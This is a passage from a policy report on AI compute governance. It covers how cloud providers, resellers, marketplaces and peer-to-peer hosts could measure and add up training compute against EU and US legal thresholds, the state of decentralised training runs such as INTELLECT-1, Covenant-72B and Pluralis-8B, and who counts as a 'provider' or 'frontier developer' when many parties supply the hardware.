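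A more ambitious idea is to build the meter into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would track clock cycles or other signs of activity, and argues that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that the figures came from the right machines. The H100's counters could be a starting point, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined operator, because they are meant for finding faults and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that timetable, laws already in force can't depend on them.

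### Resellers, marketplaces and single hosts

The discussion so far assumes one cloud provider that owns the machines and knows the customer. Other suppliers have only some of the information such a provider would have. The table shows what each could probably find out with reasonable effort.

| Supplier | Who is the customer? | Is it training? | How much compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, renting directly | Yes, after checks | Probably | A maximum for its own machines |
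| Cloud provider behind a reseller | Knows the reseller | Probably | A maximum for the reseller, perhaps for several customers together |
| Reseller | Yes, after checks | Only with readings from the machines | A maximum for what it sublets |
| Marketplace platform | Yes, after checks | Only with readings from hosts | A maximum for all the customer's rentals on the platform |
| Marketplace host | Usually not | Perhaps, from its own chips | A maximum for its own machines |
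| Peer-to-peer host | Often only a cryptographic key | Usually, because it installs the training program | Its own share |

A reseller and the cloud provider behind it could answer all three questions if they combined their records. On its own, the cloud provider might see 3,000 chips running in a single steady rhythm without knowing whose model they are training. Asking Egan and Heim's questions about subletting would solve the problem for only one layer of resale.

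A marketplace platform could install monitoring software on hosts' machines to learn what a customer is running, but it would have to trust the hosts not to tamper with it. Varied hardware also makes it harder to classify what is running. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on other types, but one trained on a gaming card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A platform that lists both would need training examples from a wide range of cards. Building-wide metering would also work badly for a host with a few servers, because Kimpson and colleagues assumed that a single job dominates the site.

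A host in a peer-to-peer network may know more than a cloud provider about what its chips are doing, since it installed the program and may have joined to help train a model. But it cannot measure the whole run itself. It depends on the coordinator, or on a public record if the network keeps one, for the number of other hosts and the total computation used so far. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such projects, warns that they increase the risk of "compute structuring", its term for splitting work to stay below a threshold.

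### Why do the suppliers' totals need adding up?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and splits the work among four sources of computing, perhaps because no single one had enough chips free at a good price. On the earlier assumptions (H100s, 90 days, 40% of peak speed), the split might look like this.

| Source | Compute | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider A | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,460 |
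| Cloud provider B, through a reseller | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,140 |
| Marketplace | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | about 810 |
| Developer's own machines | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | about 490 |
| Total | 12 × 10^24 FLOP | about 3,900 |

The training run's total compute is 20% above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the largest supplier provides less than half of it. Every supplier could keep perfect records, classify the work correctly and truthfully report that no customer had used 10^25 FLOP on its machines.

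A provider might notice signs that part of a customer's training run is taking place elsewhere. Traffic between its cluster and outside machines can suggest that they are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues also recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total, because a very fast run that stops early may have continued somewhere else. The provider still cannot determine from either sign how much computing was done elsewhere.

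Only the developer routinely has all four figures. The simplest solution is therefore to rely on the developer's report, as the EU does, and use suppliers to check parts of it. The developer could list its suppliers and ask each to confirm its own entry. The Joint Research Centre suggests a similar scheme, in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data to prove compliance, but the law does not oblige the providers to supply it. The Centre prefers a voluntary scheme partly because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would struggle to enforce a duty to supply the data. Checking with suppliers would catch a developer that misreported its use of cloud provider A, but not one that left the marketplace off the list or never reported the model.

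To find a supplier that a developer has omitted, someone has to collect records from suppliers independently of the developer. Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers report large jobs to a central body, under customer identifiers rather than legal names. The body could then add up each customer's jobs. This requires every provider to give the same customer the same identifier, so providers would have to check identities and ownership in the same way.

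The central body would also have to decide how much computing a customer must use before a supplier reports it. If suppliers reported only customers above 10^25 FLOP, there would be no reports in the example. If the level were 10^24, all the outside suppliers would report, and their figures would add up to 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the threshold even without counting the developer's own machines. But the central body would also receive many reports about customers who had trained a dozen small models or served a popular chatbot, and it would have to ask those customers what they had done.

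Lowering the reporting level does not help much when the suppliers are individual hosts. If the whole run used servers of eight H100s, each from a different host, it would involve about 490 hosts, each contributing about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the total. That is well below even the EU's 10^23 FLOP figure. A reporting level low enough to include those hosts would include almost anyone who rents out a server for a few months. On a marketplace, the platform can add up the computation supplied by all its hosts. In a peer-to-peer network, the coordinator or the network's software would have to produce the total.

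Seferis and Fist are optimistic partly because they assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of leading models. That assumption is reasonable for a run above 10^26 FLOP in one place, but poor for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only a few thousand chips, and it does not hold for a network of small hosts.

### Would checking breach confidentiality?

Customers trust cloud providers with valuable code, data and models. *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all let customers keep ownership of their data and disclose its content only when the law requires it. Even then, they try to notify the customer or redirect the request to them. A duty to inspect training runs would undermine that promise. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash against any requirement that seriously affects privacy, and compare such a backlash to the FBI's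 dispute with Apple in 2016.

One answer to privacy objections is to collect only high-level usage data, such as chip-hours and how the chips are linked, which doesn't require access to code or training data. This protects the content of a customer's work fairly well, but it protects commercial secrets less well, since a competitor would learn that a new model is coming from a list of who is using 10,000 chips and since when. Cloud providers already know such things about their own customers, but a system of shared records would pass them to more people.

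Finer measurements of a customer's chips carry a greater privacy risk. Rahman and Tajdari describe chip readings as privacy-preserving because they measure only physical effects of the computation. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals from hardware, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model processed it. Readings taken once a second reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million a second. A regulator that wants better classification may therefore have to accept a greater risk of leaks, though it could limit that risk by having the provider keep the raw readings and pass on only the result.

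Several proposals limit who receives the records. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending every customer's figures to the government. This protects honest customers, but it cannot solve the problem of the four suppliers, none of which would have had grounds for suspicion. Seferis and Fist's identifiers would hide customers' names while allowing the totals to be added, but so few companies train large models that anyone who knows the industry could probably guess who was behind the largest entries.

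Foreign customers also worry that another country's government will read the records. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and US authorities used surveillance law in 2022 to demand access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Heim and colleagues propose that American providers report an allied country's customers to that country's own government, which could then share some of the information. If other countries' suppliers did the same, this would also help with the counting, because all the reports on a French developer would go to the French government.

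## How much training can be done on capacity pooled from many owners?

Splitting a training run among many suppliers is only useful if machines far apart can train one model together. Large companies already do this across several data centres. In recent years a few start-ups have also done it, on a much smaller scale, with other people's hardware.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes between the two kinds of training in its title. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The largest developers have good reason to do this because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest runs. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computing capacity and no central body coordinates the work. No run seems to have fully met that definition yet, since a company directed each of the runs described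 below. In practice, the difference is whether one organisation or many control the hardware.

Other authors use the words differently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) calls both kinds decentralised and separates "organizational" runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, from "community-driven" ones. A regulator who reads that decentralised training is growing fast should therefore check which kind the author means.

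### Why distance slows training

The simplest way to share the work is to give every site a full copy of the model and different data to train on. Training changes each copy differently, so the sites have to exchange their changes and average them. In a single data centre, the machines normally do this after every training step.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of 4 bytes each. A full update is then 40 GB, and over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) it takes more than five minutes:

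10 × 10^9 parameters × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 × 10^11 bits

3.2 × 10^11 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 320 seconds

The fastest data-centre links would carry the same update in a tenth of a second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model of this size on servers with eight H100s each, taking about 38 minutes per 100 steps, or 23 seconds per step. At that pace, the time lost on a 1 Gbit/s link depends almost entirely on how often the sites exchange updates.

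| Sites exchange updates after | Time computing | Time exchanging | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 23 seconds | 320 seconds | 93% |
| 100 steps | 38 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 12% |
| 500 steps | 190 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 3% |

The real communication load is somewhat higher, because the usual averaging method sends about twice the size of the update over each link. Home connections are also far slower. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 with an exchange after every step would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

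### Sending fewer and smaller updates

The best-known remedy, a 2023 method called DiLoCo, lets each site train alone for up to 500 steps. Every site starts from the same copy of the model and trains on its own data. The sites then average the changes in their parameters, apply that average to the starting copy, and repeat the process from the updated model.

Training split across sites produces a slightly worse model than ordinary training with the same compute, and the gap grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a decentralised run would need about six times the compute of a centralised one to match its quality. Nobody has tested the method at anything like that scale.

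Sites can also shrink each update. Jaghouar and colleagues cut traffic 400-fold by sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 and exchanging updates every 100 steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, shrank each update much further. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site saves what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so small changes still get through eventually.

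For a model with 72 billion parameters, the method reduces an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average after every 20 minutes of computing, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others, about 37 GB in total, which takes ten minutes at that speed. It takes 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so they probably meant megabytes. If so, participants needed a connection like a data centre's, which few homes have.

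Pluralis, a start-up, splits the model among participants instead of giving each a full copy. Each participant holds a few layers and receives intermediate results from the layers before. This suits gaming cards, whose memory is too small for a whole large model, but the machines have to communicate on every training step. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compress the intermediate results about 100-fold to send them over an internet connection. The approach should get easier with larger models, because doubling the width of each layer doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

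Some post-training needs much less communication than either approach. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the ones that score best. Independent machines can generate the attempts and send them back, even with a model that is a few updates out of date. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the start-up Prime Intellect, gathered attempts from more than 800 machines to refine an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the original, although decentralisation may not have been the cause.

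### What have pooled runs achieved?

The table estimates pre-training compute as six times parameters times tokens, the method introduced earlier, and compares it with the three main legal thresholds.

| Run | Organiser and date | Contributors | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 30, with up to 14 servers at once | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6 times | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
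| Consilience 40B | Nous Research, 2025 | Approved participants only | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 times | 1/35 | 1/350 |
| Node0-7.5B | Pluralis, 2025 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade chips | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.016 times | 1/6,100 | 1/61,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, 2026 | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 times | 1/21 | 1/210 |
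| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis, 2026 | 330 machines | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.26 times | 1/390 | 1/3,900 |

Two of the five runs passed the European Commission's figure for a general-purpose model, and none came near the threshold for systemic risk. Covenant-72B, trained on Covenant AI's Templar network, appears to be the largest decentralised run whose compute can be estimated. It used about as much compute as 155 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak, which would cost between $0.5 million and $1 million to rent at the prices used earlier. A single mid-sized cloud provider could have supplied all of it. The latest run that Pluralis lists, in September 2026, tested new software by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, which took about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP (Pluralis' *What is Agora?*).

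0G Labs (2026) also claims the record. It announced in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile, and called the model 48% larger than Covenant-72B. The comparison covers only parameters, and the announcement does not give the number of training tokens. If the model was trained on 100 billion tokens, training would have taken about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventh of Covenant-72B's total. The company said it had begun training the model again in public and would release the weights.

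INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as one would expect for its compute. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained in the ordinary way on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and the larger LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1's chips spent 83% of their time computing when the sites were spread across three continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

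Covenant-72B did better, scoring 67.1% on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The comparison is a fair way to show that the method works, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training data since then probably explains part of the result. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, despite being trained with nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run, which Nous Research, a maker of open models, treated mainly as a proof that the network functioned. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company says it is now "moving from provability to performance".

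Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on training with ordinary hardware. Avraham and colleagues report that it learned almost as well as a reference model trained in one place, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. It processed 63% as many tokens as data-centre H100s with the same total computing speed would have. However, a snapshot of the project's public dashboard, taken when 61 machines were online, shows that Pluralis, the organiser, operated 92% of the computing capacity and outside contributors 8%. These shares may have changed later in the run, but the number of contributors is a poor guide to how much computing they supplied.

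Single organisations with modest means can still carry out larger training runs than pooled projects have. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open model that Open Athena began training in August 2026. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute of Covenant-72B and a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Prime Intellect also returned to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

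### How much further could decentralised training grow?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs anywhere. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

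Growth seems to have been much slower since. A 20-fold rise from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by 2026, but Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. One slow year doesn't show that the five-year trend has ended, especially since a single well-funded project could restore it.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the existing networks. It put Templar's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. The figures in Lidin and colleagues' report give a much lower speed. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and did 30 steps in a round of about 21 minutes. With 16.9 participants on average, that comes to roughly 157,000 tokens per second:

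6 × 72 × 10^9 parameters × 157,000 tokens per second = 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

By this estimate, the largest data centres were more than 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI may have counted hardware that did not contribute to Covenant-72B, or used a different measure of speed.

The legal thresholds are fixed, so decentralised runs do not need to catch up with the frontier to reach them. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's publication in March 2026, a decentralised run would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029. Judging by the record of 2026, even these later dates look optimistic.

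Such growth would need a lot of hardware, so Epoch AI looked at how much capacity earlier projects had gathered. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold but not the American ones. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so Folding@home's operations do not convert directly into training operations. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same sum would pay for an AI site able to do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners invest because the network pays them, and a training network would need a comparably reliable way to reward contributors to attract similar investment.

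The main arguments that large data centres will stay ahead concern money and hardware. Big companies can adopt any method that start-ups invent, and they can afford chips with very fast memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Large data centres also lose less time to communication. Decentralised projects' best chance of catching up is to use idle chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with less than 2% of them in any one data centre, but nobody knows how many are idle or how many owners would lend them.

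A very large run across many sites therefore seems more likely to be done by a single organisation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's *Pooling Europe's compute* (2026) considers the same approach for Europe, which had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. The paper points out that pooling adds no chips. But all of Europe's chips, running together for 90 days at 40% of peak, could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly four times the American thresholds. The main obstacle would be persuading the chips' owners to stop using them for anything else.

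Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects will probably not reach the frontier this decade, but could produce open models that lag behind it. It adds that rules that rely on training happening in large data centres cannot cover models small enough to train without one.

### Who does what in a decentralised run?

A few people make most of the decisions even when the hardware comes from many owners. The table compares Covenant-72B, which let anyone with suitable hardware take part, and Pluralis-8B, which also invited the public but screened each machine.

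| Task | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Write the training software | Covenant AI, with researchers at Mila, an AI institute | Pluralis |
| Choose the model and the data | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admit participants | No approval needed; participants register on Bittensor | A server run by Pluralis |
| Supply the chips | At least 70 participants | Pluralis and outside contributors |
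| Check the work | A validator that scores each update | Pluralis's admission and monitoring services |
| Reward participants | The Bittensor network, according to their scores | A public ranking of contributors |
| Keep the weights | Every participant has a copy; Covenant AI published them | Contributors hold parts; Pluralis stores checkpoints |

Covenant AI chose a design similar to Llama 3, prepared 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly web text and put the data online for participants to download. It expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out most hobbyists. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and uploaded their compressed model changes to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an ordinary cloud company, where everyone else could download them.

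To decide whose work counted, the validator measured how much an update improved the model on a small sample of text and ranked participants by their results over time. It gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more on random text than on their assigned text, since that suggested they had copied someone else's work or trained on the wrong data. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

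On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the network used 16.9 of those updates. If the participants whose updates were rejected did as much computing as the others, the network performed about 40% more operations than the estimate for Covenant-72B in the table.

The rewards came through Bittensor, which pays participants for evaluating models as well as for contributing them, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025). Covenant AI did not control that network and later left it. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running "decentralisation theatre". Covenant AI alleged that payments to its projects had stopped and that it had lost its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If they are true, one person had considerable power over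 the payments that kept contributors on a supposedly leaderless network.

Covenant AI also adjusted the run while it was under way. When fewer participants joined than planned, it changed the training schedule so the model could still reach its target number of tokens, and when progress stalled, it reduced the size of each combined update. Afterwards it fine-tuned the model on its own and released the weights under an open licence. This is much the same role as an ordinary developer's, which will matter in deciding who counts as the developer under the law.

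Covenant AI's power to stop the run was weaker. It could have withdrawn the remaining data or shut down its own servers, but every participant already had a full copy of the model and could have continued with others if willing to pay for the chips themselves.

Pluralis had more control. Its server checked each machine's hardware, connection and software before admitting it and assigning it a part of the model. Each machine needed a signed credential that expired after a short time, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew the credential. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the updates and ran the first and last parts of the model. Avraham and colleagues therefore concede that the run "was not decentralized", although a network without a central organiser remains their goal. Pluralis could presumably put the whole model together, because it saved checkpoints of the parts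 that contributors worked on and ran the remaining parts itself. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but this seems true only of the contributors.

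## Who counts as the developer when many parties supply the capacity?

In each pooled training run so far, a company chose the model and the data while other people supplied at least some of the chips. That company looks like the developer. The developer is harder to identify when a cloud company runs the training for its customer, or when a network has no central company, and the answer depends partly on which law applies.

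### The EU's "provider"

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, defines this as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this definition.

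Article 3 defines about 70 terms but not "develop", and its definition of a provider is ambiguous. Read literally, it might cover everyone who develops a model, but cover those who have a model developed for them only if they also place it on the market. The European Commission evidently applies the market condition to both groups, because its guidelines do not treat a contractor who builds a model for someone else as a provider.

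Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the model is free. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository, giving access to it through a programming interface (API), and putting a chatbot on a website. A company's internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

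Nothing in the definition concerns who owned the chips, who paid for them or how many parties supplied them.

The guidelines also say that a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The repository is not a "distributor", because the Act uses that term only for firms that pass on AI systems, not models. The example closest to a pooled run is a "collaborative or consortium" that has a model developed for it by different people or organisations and places it on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, and the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment.

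The Commission does not explain how to choose between the coordinator and the consortium. A sensible test might be who decided to release the model. If five universities train a model together, and one runs the project and uploads the result, that one fits the definition of provider. If they set up an association that owns the model and publishes it under its own name, the association fits better. The example does not suggest that the other universities are providers in either case. EU data-protection law can make several organisations jointly responsible for one activity, but the AI Act seems to have no equivalent for models.

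### The American "frontier developer"

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "frontier developer" in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines one as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and the codified California text on CounselStack matches it. Both also require that the person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power on the model.

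A company can meet this definition without releasing the model. One model can also have several developers. If a client commissions a model from a contractor, the client arguably initiates the training and the contractor carries it out, so both might qualify. By contrast, the EU would make only the client responsible.

The computing-power condition protects small contributors. A host that did 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run performed 10^24 operations, too few to qualify as a developer even if a court accepted that it "trained" the model. A coordinator could hardly make the same argument, since it directed all the hosts' work.

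New York's definition of a "person" includes partnerships, joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". The last phrase might cover a coordinator and its hosts together, even with no company or contract between them. California's section does not define "person". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York exempted the Empire AI Consortium, which runs a shared computing centre for research institutions in the state. The state's legislators therefore also seem to have thought that organisations sharing computers could be developers.

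The RAISE Act's original definition of a "large developer" was a poor fit for pooled training runs. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, a large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. A coordinator that received its chips from volunteers would have spent almost nothing, however large the run. The amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, replaces the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Few start-ups or networks would exceed that threshold, so the duties on large developers would still not apply to most coordinators.

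A coordinator that did pass the revenue test could easily fall under New York law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A single host in Brooklyn might be enough to place part of the development in New York.

### What if several parties modify a model in turn?

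Pooled projects can start from an existing model, as INTELLECT-2 did. The EU's one-third rule then helps decide whether the party that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission reasons that extra training with more than a third of the original compute will probably change the model significantly, and that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the new risks. It made the figure relative to avoid discouraging changes to small models, which take less compute to modify.

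An earlier draft of the guidelines used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. One H100 running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would have exceeded it. Under the final version, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

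A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The rule does not apply to the original provider or to anyone working on its behalf, because their later training is part of the same model's life cycle.

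A modifier's duties can depend on whether the original developer disclosed its training compute, because the rule sets fallback values for modifiers that cannot know or estimate that figure. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 1.9 × 10^24, which is 32% of the original. If A has published its figure, B stays below the one-third threshold. If A has kept it secret and B cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and B has used more than 57 times that amount.

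Now suppose A did publish the figure, and two more companies continue from B's version, each adding the same amount.

| Company | Compute added | Running total | Share of A's original compute | Share of the version it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | – | – |
| B | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | 32% |
| C | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | 24% |
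| D | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | 19% |

The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" is A's or the version that each company received, but under either reading no modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Together the modifiers added 95% of A's compute, and the final model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. A released a model below the threshold and did not direct the later work. D crossed the threshold with about 620 H100s running for 90 days, which would cost $2–4 million to rent.

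The Commission could still call D a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. D would then have to count the compute behind the weights it started from, which brings its total to 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the four companies had planned the sequence together, the Commission could treat them as a consortium, or treat B, C and D as working for A. But if they are strangers who each downloaded the latest version, D may honestly believe it has no duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also finds it unclear when a modifier becomes a provider, and attributes this partly to the Act's failure to define an AI model.

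The American definitions have a similar gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. Both state laws count the original run and later fine-tuning together, so the fine-tuned model, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the second company inherited the first one's compute, since the count includes the original run. Colorado's AI law partly avoids this problem by treating people who intentionally and substantially modify a system as developers, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

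### Five ways to supply the capacity

The table gives the most likely answers for five arrangements, assuming each model passes the relevant threshold and somebody releases it in the EU.

| Arrangement | Provider in the EU | Frontier developer in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A firm rents one cluster | The firm | The firm |
| A cloud runs the training as a managed service | Usually the customer | The customer, and perhaps the cloud |
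| A marketplace assembles capacity from hosts | The customer | The customer |
| A named coordinator uses volunteer hosts | The coordinator | The coordinator; in New York perhaps the whole group |
| A token-governed network has no company behind it | Perhaps the network, or whoever controls the release | In New York perhaps the group; in California unclear |

#### A firm that rents one cluster

Suppose a French start-up rents 3,900 H100s from a cloud company for 90 days, trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it. The start-up developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name, so it is the provider.

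The cloud provider was essential to the project, but it does not meet the Act's definition of a developer because it neither released the model nor put its name on it. This is true even if its engineers took part in the development, which one could argue because they may have replaced failed chips or helped to tune the software, and the Act does not define "develops".

If the start-up trained the model for a bank that releases it as its own, the bank is the provider instead, even if it has never dealt with the cloud company.

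The start-up's duties are less clear if it keeps the model for itself. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this model passes the 10^25 threshold, the Commission could argue that the start-up has duties. The start-up could answer that it has never placed anything on the market.

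#### A cloud that runs the training

In a managed service, the customer might supply its documents and choose a model size, and the cloud company's software and staff do the rest. An insurer that buys this service and releases the model under its own brand is the provider, because it has had a model developed. The cloud company acts as a contractor.

The main argument against this answer is that the cloud may have made nearly all the technical decisions and may still hold the resulting model. When it is unclear whether the original provider or a customer modified a model, as when a customer fine-tunes through an API, the Commission's guidelines treat control over the weights as a possibly important factor. A newer AI Office document also links responsibility to operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.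 If the cloud adapts its own model for the insurer and keeps the adapted weights on its own servers, it probably remains the provider.

Who counts as the developer may therefore depend on whether the insurer can take the weights and run them elsewhere. The cloud provider's position would also change if it offered the same model to other customers under its own name.

Cloud companies face more risk under the American definitions. A cloud company whose staff set up, start and supervise a run above 10^26 operations has "trained" the model in the ordinary sense, and has also used the computing power. It could therefore be a frontier developer alongside its customer, and a large cloud company would easily pass the $500 million revenue test. The company could reply that developers are expected to manage the model's risks under these laws, which a contractor with no say over its release cannot do.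 That reading seems reasonable, but the wording does not require it. A cautious cloud company might ask customers to start the training jobs themselves, although it would be odd for legal responsibility to depend on who starts the job.

#### A marketplace that assembles the machines

A customer could rent 810 H100s through a marketplace, in servers of eight from about 100 hosts, and perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The customer chooses the model, holds its weights and releases it, so the customer is the model's provider even though about 100 hosts own the hardware. Most hosts would not know that the customer was training a model.

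The platform's role is harder to judge if its software does more than match customers with hosts. It might also choose the machines, divide the job among them, check the results and move work when a host disconnects. The customer would then be buying something close to a managed service, and the same arguments about weights and control would apply to the platform even though it owns no chips.

The platform would clearly be the provider if it ordered a training run to advertise its hosts and published the model under its own brand. If it only listed the customer's finished model in a catalogue, the Commission's repository example would apply and the customer would remain the provider. An anonymous customer that disappears after the release is still the provider. The Commission might ask the platform for payment records, but the platform does not take on the customer's duties.

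#### A named coordinator with volunteer hosts

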